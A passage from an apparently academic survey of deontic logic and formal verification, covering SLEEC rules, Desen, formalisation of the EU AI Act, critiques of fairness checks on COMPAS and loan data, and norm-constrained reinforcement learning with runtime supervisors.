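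Deciding whether a set of formulas has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. Soldà and colleagues identify a fragment that covers their examples and has a polynomial translation into linear temporal logic (LTL). They plan to implement the logic with existing solvers. They do not study refinement, but the translation suggests a way to use refinement, since trace inclusion preserves LTL formulas. The lender would have to repeat the translation whenever it added a rule, because a new exception can cancel conclusions that the earlier rules supported.

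### Can linear temporal logic express norms?

That translation is relevant to a dispute over whether LTL suits real norms. Governatori doubted that it does, while Alechina, Dastani and Logan attributed the problem to his choice of formulas. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argues that each side is right about a different task.

Suppose LTL had a formula that meant "*p* is obligatory when *q*" and was true of exactly the traces that comply with that norm. Its negation would mean "*p* is not obligatory when *q*", which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so any trace that complies with the obligation also complies with the permission. The formula and its negation would then both have to be true of that trace, which is impossible. The argument needs only one obligation that some trace can fulfil.

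LTL can still describe the compliant traces, and Alechina, Dastani and Logan used it this way. If *p* is obligatory when *q* holds, the formula is G (*q* → *p*). An exception becomes part of the condition, so if *p* is obligatory except when *r* holds, the formula is G (¬*r* → *p*). For larger norm sets, Neufeld gives an algorithm that goes through every combination of basic facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions, determines what is obligatory in each case, and the algorithm forbids every combination that contains a violation.

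This algorithm loses the duty to notify in the leak example. A leak by the service violates the prohibition whether or not the lender then sends a notice, so the resulting formula forbids both outcomes and doesn't distinguish between them. Neufeld's own alternative is a supervisor that consults a deontic theorem prover while a trained agent runs.

One good defence of temporal logic is that we can use several formulas and rank them. G ¬*d* describes full compliance, and G (*d* → F *n*) describes the next best behaviour. A service that leaks fails the first but can still satisfy the second. Alechina, Dastani and Logan similarly separated traces that make up for a violation from those that don't. A second defence is that dCTL's repair formula R F Notified is equivalent to an LTL formula once the model has labels for its normal states. A third is to replace true and false with degrees of violation.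 *Robust computation tree logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for branching-time logic, starting from the idea that small violations of a system's assumptions should cause only small violations of its guarantees.

These replies are largely enough for a refinement check. The developer needs formulas that sort traces, and trace inclusion preserves those formulas if the specification includes the leak. But someone still has to work out what counts as a violation before writing the formulas, which was part of Governatori's objection. If a new law exempts encrypted data from the duty to notify, the lender can't tell from G (*d* → F *n*) that the formula should change, and has to derive it again from the norms.

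## From general principles to requirements a tool can check

The loan service's norms were precise from the start, because they referred to states such as HighRisk and steps such as a request for review. But a lender may start from a principle such as "treat applicants fairly" or "be transparent", which somebody has to turn into events and measurements before a refinement check can begin. Researchers have developed methods and tools for this, mostly for robots, and have begun to formalise the European Union's AI Act.

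### Interpretation before proof

"Treat applicants fairly" does not determine a set of traces, and a lender could interpret it in at least two ways:

- The service applies the same risk threshold to every applicant.
- The approval rates for men and women differ by at most five percentage points.

Both are precise enough to check, for example against recorded decisions. But if risk scores are distributed differently among men and women, a service can satisfy the first and violate the second. Logic cannot settle which one the principle means, because that depends on the law, the purpose of the principle and the people it is meant to protect.

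A gluing invariant can record the choice. Suppose the specification has a variable *fair*, and the invariant relates "*fair* is true" to the detailed states in which the two approval rates differ by at most five points. A developer can prove that *fair* stays true, and a reviewer can see what the lender meant by it. But the invariant does not justify the choice. As with the cut-off for high risk, the proof would also succeed if the invariant allowed a gap of thirty points.

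*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that what people find obviously reasonable in a given situation is very hard to formulate as requirements. One way to avoid the difficulty is to leave the hard words undefined. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that uses bank data to study mental health. One of its constraints requires a responsible system to be fair, but "fair" is a basic predicate that stands for a fairness criterion no formula defines.

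Adedeji and colleagues used Z3, an automated solver, to show that their constraints are consistent. In the example Z3 found, the system never collects or uses any data. They then described violations, such as using data without valid consent, and Z3 found each one impossible. This is weak evidence, because each violation contradicts a constraint they had already given Z3. They did confirm that the constraints allow data collection when all the ethical requirements hold. They acknowledge that deciding whether a participant is able to consent may require a clinician's judgement.

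### From a principle to a rule in five stages

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a more systematic process. They abbreviate the five kinds of norm in the title to SLEEC. Their example is ALMI, a prototype home robot that helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help after a fall. The process has five stages:

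1. *Capabilities.* The team lists what the robot can perceive and do. Events happen at a moment, such as a fall or an emergency call. Measures are values that the robot can read when it needs them, such as whether the user assents to a call.
2. *Rules.* Lawyers, ethicists, engineers, users and others choose the relevant principles, find a practical proxy for each, and write rules about the robot's capabilities.
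3. *Checks on the rules.* Tools look for conflicts, redundant rules and missing cases.
4. *Implementation.* The rules shape the training data and become guardrails, which monitor the robot and restrict its actions while it runs.
5. *Verification.* A tool checks a model of the robot against the rules.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one or end the project. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancellation as a good outcome if the team cannot build a robot that follows the norms.

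The team interprets the principles in the second stage. For autonomy, it chose as the proxy the user's assent, which the robot detects by voice recognition. Like a gluing invariant, the proxy does not show that the interpretation is right. For example, a confused user who says yes without understanding the question counts as assenting.

### How to read a SLEEC rule

A SLEEC rule states what must happen after a trigger. A rule for the loan service might be:

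**when** ApplicationReceived **and** documentsComplete
**then** DecisionSent **within** 30 days
**unless** fraudSuspected **then** CaseReferred **within** 2 days

Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one. Under the rule, when an application arrives with complete documents, the service must send a decision within thirty days. If it suspects fraud, it must instead refer the case to an investigator within two days. A response can also forbid an event for a limited time, as in "**not** DecisionSent **within** 2 days".

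The word **otherwise** adds a fallback duty that applies when a deadline is missed, which is a simple form of contrary-to-duty norm. Under "DecisionSent **within** 30 days **otherwise** DelayExplained", a service that misses the deadline must explain the delay to the applicant but no longer has to send a decision, because the fallback replaces the original duty. A lender who wants to require both has to write another rule.

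"Unless" can be hard to interpret. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) reports that earlier work treated it as an inclusive "or", which led to logical inconsistencies. A second exception complicates interpretation further, as in an example from *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* by Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). A firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case it need do neither.

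Suppose the temperature is 40°C and nobody is nearby. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the last exception priority, so the drone has no duty. But the last exception could instead qualify only the exception before it. On that reading, it has no effect when nobody is nearby, and the drone must sound the alarm. Mirani reports in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* that different works choose between these readings arbitrarily, and considers the readings computationally equivalent. But the two readings give this drone different duties, so the people who approve a rule need to know which one the tool uses.

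### Conflicts, redundant rules and missing cases

ALMI's fire rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Its fall rule requires a call within four minutes of a fall if the user assents, and forbids a call during those four minutes if the user does not. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The fire rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids one until minute four.

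Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This works if the fall comes first, but it can fail if the smoke alarm does. Suppose the user falls and refuses help ninety seconds after the alarm, before the robot has called. The ban then lasts until two and a half minutes after the alarm, past the two-minute deadline.

This still counts as a conflict under Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition, even if the robot could have avoided it by calling sooner. Two rules conflict if events that both allow can lead to a point where nothing more can happen, or where only time can pass. In the paper's description of the finished robot, the smoke alarm takes priority, which would solve the problem. The revised fall rule does not include this priority, so a check of the rules cannot account for it.

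The fall rule also fails when the user is unconscious. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the rule forbids a call for four minutes and never requires one afterwards. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot now has to detect responsiveness. However, the guardrail that Calinescu and colleagues then describe blocks the call unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies. This brings back the original flaw, so the implementation must be checked as well as the rule.

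In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define such faults for a whole set of rules *R*. Let L(*R*) be the set of traces that fulfil every rule in *R*.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing a rule *r* allows no new traces: L(*R* \ {*r*}) ⊆ L(*R*) | "Decide within 60 days" beside "decide within 30 days" |
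| Vacuous conflict | No trace in L(*R*) triggers *r* | After a request, open the curtains within 30 minutes, but not within 40 |
| Situational conflict | After some history that breaks no rule, triggering *r* makes a violation unavoidable | The fall rule and the fire rule |
| Over-restrictiveness | No trace in L(*R*) contains a behaviour that the system needs | A robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, but should stay for 30 |
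| Insufficiency | Some trace in L(*R*) contains a behaviour that the system must avoid | A rule that requires a decision still allows a refusal without reasons |

The definition of a vacuous conflict avoids the difficulty with contradictory norm sets in Deontic STAIRS, because the contradiction can be detected even if a system never triggers a rule.

A tool can check for each fault by testing whether a set of traces is empty, except for situational conflicts, which need a separate encoding. For example, *r* is redundant if no trace fulfils the other rules and violates *r*. The tool translates the test into a first-order formula and uses a solver to check whether anything satisfies it. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes how the tool analyses the solver's proof to find the cause of a fault, then explains the cause in a form that people without training in logic can read.

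Some redundancies involve more than two rules. Suppose one rule requires a robot to signal immediately after a request that it will open the curtains, and a second requires it to open them within twenty minutes of the signal. A third rule that requires it to open them within thirty minutes of the request is then redundant, but only because of the first two together. The method of Getir Yaman and colleagues would miss this because it compares two rules at a time, though this also keeps each check small. They expect a system to have tens of rules, and forty rules would give 780 pairs to compare.

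The test for insufficiency finds missing cases only if someone has described the behaviour to avoid. If nobody thinks to describe refusals that give no reasons, the tool will not report that the rules allow them.

Feng and colleagues evaluated their method in nine case studies, which included care robots, factory robots and drones that detect tree diseases. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, and the analysis found 62 faults, roughly one for every four rules. Even carefully written rules therefore seem to need this kind of debugging. The faults counted were problems in how the rules relate to each other and to the behaviours people described, so a rule that misinterprets a principle could still pass.

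### Checking a robot's design against the rules

Once the rules pass these checks, Getir Yaman and colleagues use a refinement check in tock-CSP to determine whether the system follows them. CSP (communicating sequential processes) describes systems by the events they take part in. Tock-CSP adds an event called *tock*, which marks the passing of one unit of time, a second in the drone example.

Their tool translates each rule into a process that waits for the trigger, reads the relevant measures and then monitors the response. When the response is complete, the process waits for the next trigger. The form of the response determines what it allows:

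| Response | What the process allows |
|---|---|
| *e* | Any number of *tocks*, then *e* |
| *e* **within** *d* | *e* after at most *d* *tocks* |
| *e* **within** *d* **otherwise** *f* | *e* before time *d* runs out, after which *f* replaces it |
| **not** *e* **within** *d* | *d* *tocks* without *e* |

The first step in checking whether a model of the system conforms to a rule is to remove from each of the model's traces every event that does not appear in the rule, except the *tocks*. The model conforms if every resulting trace is also a trace of the rule's process, with the same values for the measures. This is trace inclusion, restricted to what the rule is about. The model can come from RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and a model checker called FDR performs the comparison.

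Getir Yaman and colleagues checked a small model of the firefighting drone against two rules. If a person is nearby when the camera starts, the drone must sound an alarm within two seconds. After sounding the alarm, it must not fly home for five minutes. The model satisfied the first rule and violated the second. In the counterexample, the drone sounds the alarm, and a second later its battery becomes critical and it flies home. FDR's result doesn't show whether the design or the rule is at fault. An engineer might well decide that a drone with a nearly empty battery should be allowed to fly home.

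A similar check on ALMI found that, in one candidate design, the robot could take too long to abandon the cooking task when the user fell. The counterexample shows five minutes between the fall and the emergency call, one minute more than the rule allows. Once a RoboChart model passes, existing tools can translate it into code. But the check doesn't test whether the measures are accurate. If the voice recognition wrongly registers a refusal as assent, the robot can make the emergency call against the user's wishes even though its model conforms to the rule.

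Because conformance compares traces, it suits prohibitions, as well as obligations with deadlines. If an obligation has no deadline, its process allows time to pass forever, so an idle service would conform.

The published translation also has difficulty with overlapping cases, because a rule's process does not accept a second trigger until it has dealt with the first. If a second application arrives before the service has decided the first, the check reports a violation. A lender would need to model each application separately, as the six-state service does. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem because their definition applies to every occurrence of the trigger.

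The right to a review is the hardest to protect. A lender could write the rule "**when** ReviewRequested **then** ReviewHeld **within** 14 days", but this only covers what happens after a request. If a developer removes the button for requesting a review, ReviewRequested can never occur. Getir Yaman and colleagues check a system only against rules whose events it can perform, so their check would skip this rule. The lender therefore has to confirm separately that applicants can still request a review.

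Getir Yaman and colleagues expect the rules themselves to stay simple, but the number of states in a detailed model can grow too fast for FDR to check, as FDR is not optimised for timed models. They suggest theorem proving as an alternative.

### Desen and norms that people can break

Software can block some violations, but preventing others depends on people. Hospital software can control who opens a patient's record, but it can't stop physicians from talking about what they have read. *Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) therefore describes a system in two parts. Mechanisms control what the software lets people do, and norms state what people may expect of one another.

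Each norm names a subject, an object, a condition and a result. The object is the other party to the norm. In the loan service, the three norms could be:

| Norm | Subject | Object | Condition | Result | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Lender | Applicant | An application arrives | A decision | Lender |
| Prohibition | Employee | Lender | The risk is high | An approval | Employee |
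| Authorization | Applicant | Lender | The lender refuses the application | A review | Lender |

An authorization is a right in the strong sense, because the lender violates it if a refused applicant cannot get a review. Unlike SLEEC rules, Desen's norms also record who owes what to whom.

To check whether a design meets a requirement *r*, a tool builds a transition system from the mechanisms. The domain assumptions must hold, and at least one state must satisfy all the norms. From every such state, every path must eventually reach *r*. Desen allows people to break norms, but the check ignores states where they do. A hospital's design could therefore be correct even if its physicians leak records every day. Kafalı and colleagues use simulations to study how designs perform when people may violate norms.

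The check's printed condition for each norm is ∀G *sat* → ∀F *r*, where *sat* means that the norm is satisfied. This condition is automatically true if any path reaches a state where the norm is not satisfied, so ∀G (*sat* → ∀F *r*) fits the explanation better. The tool counts an authorization as satisfied only when someone uses it. If a refused applicant never asks for a review, that run never reaches a state that satisfies all the norms, so the check does not test *r* on it.

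If a design fails, the designer changes it with one of Desen's patterns and checks it again. Some patterns strengthen a norm. A commitment or prohibition becomes stronger if it applies in more cases, or if it demands or forbids more. As in Deontic STAIRS, whatever satisfies the stronger version also satisfies the weaker one. Other patterns weaken a norm, add a new one, or move a control between software and people.

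In one example, a hospital lets physicians read patient records on their phones. An unattended phone could expose the records, so the "Responsibility" pattern adds a commitment by the physician to lock the phone. It also adds the assumption that the physician is trustworthy, meaning that they will keep the commitment. The hospital has to judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

Kafalı and colleagues call this process refinement, but the patterns that weaken norms are not refinements in the sense used for Deontic STAIRS, so the designer has to verify the requirements again after using them. The patterns are more useful as a guide to redesign. Kafalı and colleagues found in a study that the patterns helped people with little experience of modelling norms.

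### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The AI Act combines many kinds of norm that different logics were designed to handle. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) identifies these kinds of norm in the text and suggests a logic for each.

| Feature | Example in the Act | Suggested logic |
|---|---|---|
| Duties after a violation | Providers must correct a high-risk system that does not conform (Article 20) | Dyadic deontic logic, which separates ideal duties from actual ones |
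| Duties of particular parties | Providers must have a quality management system (Article 16) | "Sees to it that" logic |
| Beliefs | The duty to correct a system depends on what the provider has reason to believe (Article 20) | Epistemic logic |
| Time | Importers must verify a system before placing it on the market (Article 23) | Temporal logic |
| Exceptions | The police may use real-time biometric identification in some cases (Article 5) | Non-monotonic logic, which can withdraw conclusions |
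| Vague terms | These uses must be "strictly necessary" (Article 5) | Fuzzy logic, which has degrees of truth |

They then encoded some articles in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Standard deontic logic worked for the prohibitions in Article 5, and dyadic deontic logic worked for duties after a violation. Duties of particular parties were harder to encode. For one "sees to it that" logic, the tool could not find a model to confirm that the encoding was consistent, presumably because all its models are infinite. Two simpler alternatives worked only in part. The experiments did not cover beliefs, time, exceptions, vague terms, or a logic that combines all of these features.

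Even a successful encoding depends on interpretation. Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Lawniczak and Benzmüller's encoding defines harm as physical or psychological harm and does not mention significance. If a system caused people only large financial losses, the encoding would not count them as harm, though Article 5 might well cover them. The prover's results would follow correctly from the encoding but would not reveal this mismatch with the Act.

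Article 20 shows how many choices a checker has to make. Suppose the loan service counts as a high-risk system, and its provider writes the rule "**when** FaultFound **then** ServiceDisabled **within** 1 day". Each part of this rule adds something that the article leaves open:

- *The trigger.* The duty also applies to a provider who has "reason to consider" that the system does not conform. A provider who ignores complaints and never looks for the fault would never trigger this rule.
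- *The deadline.* The provider must act "immediately", which could mean an hour or a week.
- *The response.* The provider may correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate". Somebody has to decide which response suits which fault.

The article also does not state what follows if the system conforms. To fit the pattern of Chisholm's paradox, Lawniczak and Benzmüller add that the provider must then take no corrective action. They acknowledge that "need not" may be a better interpretation than "must not". Under "must not", a lender that withdrew a conforming credit model as a precaution would violate the norm.

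Mirani points out that the Act also does not explain how providers should check compliance. Lawniczak and Benzmüller expect the more concrete rules that follow from the Act to be more relevant for formalisation. If those rules leave such terms open, two providers could formalise the same article differently and each prove that its own system complies.

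## Checking learned behaviour against deontic specifications

The tools in the last section check rules, or designs that engineers wrote to follow those rules. A credit model trained on past loans has no such design. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the data, without proving at any step that the result respects a specification. A lender who wants to know whether the model follows its norms therefore has to check it after training.

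The lender can examine the system's past decisions, check a model of the learned policy, or check each action just before the system takes it. Past decisions are weak evidence of how the system would treat applicants unlike those in the records. Checking a model covers every case the model represents, but the results apply to the system only if the model is accurate. Checking each action doesn't require a complete model, but it covers only the system's next action.

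### Recorded decisions on defendants and borrowers

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025; revised March 2026) checks recorded decisions. Its two examples are COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and a dataset of loan applications.

Their logic adds linear time and quantifiers to standard deontic logic. They wrote five properties for each system and used the Z3 solver to test them. In the table, G means "always" and F means "eventually", and each formula applies to every person or pair of people in the data.

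| Property | Formula | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (a): the system may assess people with prior offences | G P (Priors → Assessed) | Satisfied |
| COMPAS (b): it must assess people without using sensitive attributes | O (¬Sensitive → Assessed) | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS (c): it must not label people as reoffenders based on sensitive attributes | ¬P (Sensitive → Labelled) | Not satisfied |
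| COMPAS (d): it must not label people who have no prior offences | ¬P (¬Priors → Labelled) | Not satisfied |
| COMPAS (e): people with the label can eventually appeal | G (Labelled → F P Appeal) | Satisfied |
| Loan (a): every applicant must get a decision | G (Applied → O (Approved ∨ ¬Approved)) | Satisfied |
| Loan (b): applicants who meet a financial criterion get the loan | G ((GoodCredit ∨ GoodIncome) → Approved) | Satisfied |
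| Loan (c): similar applicants must get the same outcome | O (Similar → SameOutcome) | Not satisfied |
| Loan (d): the system must not base decisions on sensitive attributes | ¬P (Sensitive → Approved) | Not satisfied |
| Loan (e): refused applicants can eventually appeal | G (¬Approved → F P Appeal) | Satisfied |

Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical, because each fails at least two properties. That conclusion depends on how they connected the statements in the formulas to columns of data:

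| Statement | COMPAS data | Loan data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: the system considers sensitive attributes | The person is African-American | The applicant is female |
| Appeal: the system permits an appeal | The score category is "High" | The lender refused the application |
| Labelled: the system labels the person as a reoffender | The score is at least 5 | |
| Assessed: the system assesses the person | The column *is_recid* contains 1 | |
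| Similar: two applicants have similar finances | | Credit scores and incomes differ by no more than set amounts |

### What the formulas require

Priya and Rao intend COMPAS property (c) to forbid labels based on race. In standard deontic logic, however, "not permitted" means "obligatory that not", and an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. Therefore

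¬P (Sensitive → Labelled) is equivalent to O (Sensitive ∧ ¬Labelled).

With the columns above, this formula means that everyone in the data ought to be African-American and to have a low score. Similarly, loan property (d) means that every applicant ought to be a woman whom the lender refuses.

Replacing the arrow with "and" would not be enough, because the formula ¬P (Sensitive ∧ Labelled) forbids the label for every African-American defendant, whatever their criminal record. Whether a decision is based on race depends on what the system would have decided if the person's race had been different. Priya and Rao define this idea as counterfactual fairness, but none of the ten properties uses it.

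Loan property (c) comes closest because it compares two applicants, but a lender can violate it without using gender. Suppose credit scores within ten points count as similar, and a lender approves exactly those applicants who score at least 650. Two applicants with equal incomes and scores of 645 and 655 then get different outcomes, which violates the property. Priya and Rao attribute the failure in their data to a disparity between men and women, although the formula does not mention gender.

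Some of the satisfied properties require very little. Loan property (a) makes it obligatory that the system either approves an application or does not. This is a tautology, so even the idle loan service, which never decides anything, would satisfy it. For loan property (e), the encoding defines "the system permits an appeal" as "the lender refused the application". The data contain no information about appeals, so the check assumes that refused applicants are permitted to appeal, which is what it should test.

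The column for Assessed is also wrong. In the public COMPAS data, *is_recid* records whether a person went on to reoffend, not whether the system assessed them. COMPAS property (b) therefore means that everyone who is not African-American ought to reoffend.

Priya and Rao illustrate the failure of this property with a person who has a score of 1 and an outcome of 1. A score of 1 is too low for the label to be 1, so the outcome probably comes from *is_recid*. If so, COMPAS wrongly predicted that this person would not reoffend, but that error is not evidence about whether it used race. The person also satisfies the formula, because Assessed is true.

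### What the solver can conclude

Z3 checks whether a set of assertions can all be true together. In their printed listings, Priya and Rao first assert the recorded data about each person, then add the five properties one at a time and run the solver after each.

The listings declare permission and obligation as functions, *Perm* and *Obl*, that take a truth value and a time and return a truth value. They include no axioms for either, so Z3 can use any functions of this type, even ones that make something obligatory but not permitted. If the five COMPAS properties were checked in separate solvers, each would be satisfiable whatever the data. An *Obl* that always returns true satisfies (b), a *Perm* that always returns true satisfies (a) and (e), and a *Perm* that always returns false satisfies (c) and (d).

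In sequence, the properties interfere with each other. If anyone in the data has no prior offences, Priors → Assessed is true of them, so (a) requires *Perm* to return true for a true input. If anyone is not African-American, Sensitive → Labelled is true of them, so (c) requires *Perm* to return false for a true input. These requirements conflict because *Perm* receives only a truth value, not the statement it came from.

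As printed, the COMPAS listing would therefore return "satisfiable" for (a) and (b) and "unsatisfiable" for the other three. The reported results differ for (b) and (e). This listing could not produce the reported result for (e), because it never retracts an assertion, and adding assertions cannot make a contradictory set consistent. The loan listing would give the opposite of the reported results for (c), (d) and (e).

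A simpler reading fits all ten results: "obligatory φ" means φ, "not permitted φ" means ¬φ, and "permitted φ" is true whatever the data. Priya and Rao may have used something like it, because their worked proof for COMPAS property (b) leaves out *Obl*. On this reading, COMPAS passes (c) only if everyone in the data is African-American and has a low score, and a lender passes loan property (d) only if every applicant is a woman whom it refuses. Even a fair system would fail these properties on any realistic dataset. The reading also assumes that whatever is obligatory is true, which Priya and Rao note is not valid in standard deontic logic. The results therefore do not help determine whether COMPAS or the lender discriminates.

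The listings also leave out the paper's axioms about ethical systems. Under one axiom, a system is ethical if an external algorithm explains its decisions, and under another, every ethical system is permanently fair. Together they imply that a lender could make a biased credit model permanently fair by adding an explanation tool.

Priya and Rao describe their method as bounded satisfiability checking, not an exhaustive search of a system's states. They check recorded inputs and outputs, not the model's weights or training, and make no claim about the correctness or intent of the deployed systems. They also acknowledge that definitions of fairness conflict and that theirs covers only some of them. These stated limits would restrict what a correct check could establish, but they do not address the errors in the formulas and the encoding.

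Some checks need only recorded decisions, not a solver or a deontic operator. A lender can count the loans it granted at high risk and the decisions it made after the deadline, or compare approval rates for men and women. But the records cannot show whether applicants who never asked for a review could have had one. They usually do not show what the system would have decided about the same applicant with a different gender either. The lender needs to examine the system itself to find that out.

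### Which duties a driving model implies

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) developed an early method for checking models of agents in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*. They used the dominance ought, under which an agent ought to bring about whatever all its optimal actions guarantee. Their example was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel's Mobileye division proposed for self-driving cars. They left out two rules, including "be careful of areas with limited visibility", as too vague to formalize.

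Even the clearer rules had to be worded carefully. A car ought not to hit another from behind, but it cannot fulfil this duty once a collision is unavoidable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore require only that the car not cause a collision "deliberately", meaning when it could have done otherwise. This duty no longer applies once a collision is unavoidable, even if the car made it unavoidable by speeding. They leave that case for a test engineer to investigate.

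Another rule is that right of way "is given, not taken". The first formula for this rule requires a car either not to proceed or to have the right of way from everyone else. If the car slides on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, the formula implies that it ought to make everyone else give way. A revised version gives all the cars together a duty to grant someone the right of way, and gives each car a duty not to proceed without it. This does not fully solve the problem, because a sliding car still has a duty to see to it that it has the right of way.

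The rules also warn against waiting forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state that a model can contain both this duty not to wait and the duty about right of way if every optimal action includes a possible future in which the car proceeds without the right of way. But by their definition, the car has a duty to follow a rule only if it follows the rule in every future that an optimal action leaves open, so such a model would not contain the right-of-way duty.

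Their algorithm determines whether a model implies a given duty. The model gives each transition a weight and combines the weights along a run into the run's value. For example, the weight could be the time to a collision, and a run's value could be the shortest such time along it. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each action available at the start, build a version of the model in which every run begins with that action.
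2. Find the highest and lowest values of the runs in each version.
3. Discard an action if its highest value is below the lowest value of another action. The remaining actions are optimal.
4. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every run that begins with an optimal action satisfies the formula.

If every optimal action passes, the model implies the duty. Excluding the time needed to compute the values, the running time grows exponentially with the length of the formula but linearly with the size of the model.

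For the faulty loan service in HighRisk, the algorithm gives the same results as the earlier analysis. It discards neither action under the original values, and it finds a duty to refuse once a high-risk approval loses six points.

The algorithm can miss duties when other agents are involved. In the earlier guarantor example, approval with a guarantor dominated both other actions, so the service ought to require one. But the values of approval with a guarantor (10 or 6) overlap with those of approval without one (10 or 0), so the algorithm discards only refusal. It finds a duty to approve but no duty to require a guarantor.

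The method also finds duties that nobody intended. If every optimal action writes an entry in a log, the service has a duty to write that entry, even if the lender never considered the log when choosing the values.

A positive answer from the algorithm means only that the model's values imply a duty. The agent fulfils the duty if it chooses optimal actions, but the algorithm does not test whether it chooses them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present the check as a design step, since engineers should know that a system has the right duties before they build a controller to fulfil them. They report no implementation of the algorithm.

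### Improving a policy under a constraint

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) go on to change the agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Their agents act in a Markov decision process, a model that gives a reward for each state and the probability of each next state for every state and action. The learned policy chooses one action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

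In their logic, an action is optimal if it has the highest expected value. This meets Bartha's objection that Horty's framework could not represent probabilities. A norm also includes a probability. For example, a lender could require a decision to follow with probability at least 0.9:

Pr≥0.9 (F Decided).

Makarova and Abbas look for the policy with the highest value among those that satisfy such a formula. The rewards represent the agent's task, and the formula represents the norm. Their algorithm works as follows:

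1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. For each state *s*, compute the policy's value and the probability *x*(*s*) that a run from *s* satisfies the part of the formula inside Pr, here F Decided.
3. For each action *a* in *s*, compute *Y*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *x*(*s′*), where *T* is the probability that *a* leads from *s* to *s′*.
4. Keep the actions for which *Y* is at least the required probability. If success is impossible from *s*, keep all the actions.
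5. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected value if this improves the policy.
6. Repeat until the policy stops changing.

The paper's main theorem is that the final policy satisfies the formula and is a local optimum, meaning that changing the action in any single state cannot increase the policy's value without violating the formula. A policy that differs in several states may still be better.

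The proof has a gap. *Y* is the probability of success if the agent takes the new action once and then returns to the old policy. But after the switch, the agent takes the new action every time it reaches that state.

This can go wrong in the idle loan service. Suppose an agent in Received can assess the application, which leads to a decision, or wait, which leads back to Received. Received has a reward of 1, perhaps because delay saves the lender money, and Decided is a final state with a reward of 0. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The first policy is to assess, so its value is 1 and a decision is certain. After a single wait, the old policy would still assess, so *Y* for waiting is 1 and waiting passes step 4. Waiting once and then assessing has a value of 1.9, so the algorithm switches to waiting. The new policy waits forever and has a value of 10, but the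 probability of a decision is 0.

The algorithm can't recover from this, because switching back would lower the value. It could avoid the mistake by recomputing the probability for the new policy before accepting a change. The algorithm can also exclude policies that satisfy the norm, because the norm applies from the initial state but step 4 requires the same probability in nearly every state.

Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on a model with four states and a robot navigation model with six, both small enough that the best policy could be found by trying every policy. On the four-state model, the algorithm found the best policy for both of the formulas they tried. On the robot model, it stopped at local optima. In one test, where the robot had to reach a target with probability at least 0.3, the best policy had a value of 78.71, but the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value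 of 26.03.

Random exploration sometimes helped. In this version, the algorithm occasionally switches to a random action from those that pass step 4, even if the value falls. In another test, the robot had to reach a goal with probability at least 0.85 without entering a hazard first. In one run, the algorithm accepted a drop in value from 149.71 to 149.53 and then reached the best value, 168.42. At the most successful setting, 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. Each of the four timed cases took less than a fifth of a second, but the algorithm works from a short table of states and actions, which an agent controlled by a large neural network doesn't have.

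Deontic logic's role in this method is mainly interpretive. In theory, the agent's duties come from a second reward that ranks possible futures by how well they follow the norm. But the algorithm never uses this reward, and it would treat an ordinary engineering requirement the same way as a norm. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that if no reward for single states can represent a norm, someone has to specify the best futures with a logical formula, and deriving duties from rewards then serves little purpose.

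### Filtering actions as the agent chooses them

The Normative Supervisor, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021, checks a trained agent while it runs. At each step, it translates what the agent observes into facts and adds the norms as rules in defeasible deontic logic. The theorem prover SPINdle derives what is obligatory, and the supervisor removes non-compliant actions (*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, 2022). The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest learned value.

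The norms include "counts as" rules, which connect an agent's actions to the more general terms that norms use. In the loan service, approving and refusing both count as deciding. Suppose the service has a duty to decide today and can approve, refuse or wait. Neufeld gives two ways to check these actions:

- The first runs the prover once and removes every action that it can show to be forbidden. No norm directly forbids waiting, so the lender may have to add a rule that does.
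- The second runs the prover once for each action, on the assumption that the agent takes it. It removes an action if something obligatory does not follow from the facts. If the service waits, "the service decides" does not follow, so the supervisor removes waiting without an extra rule.

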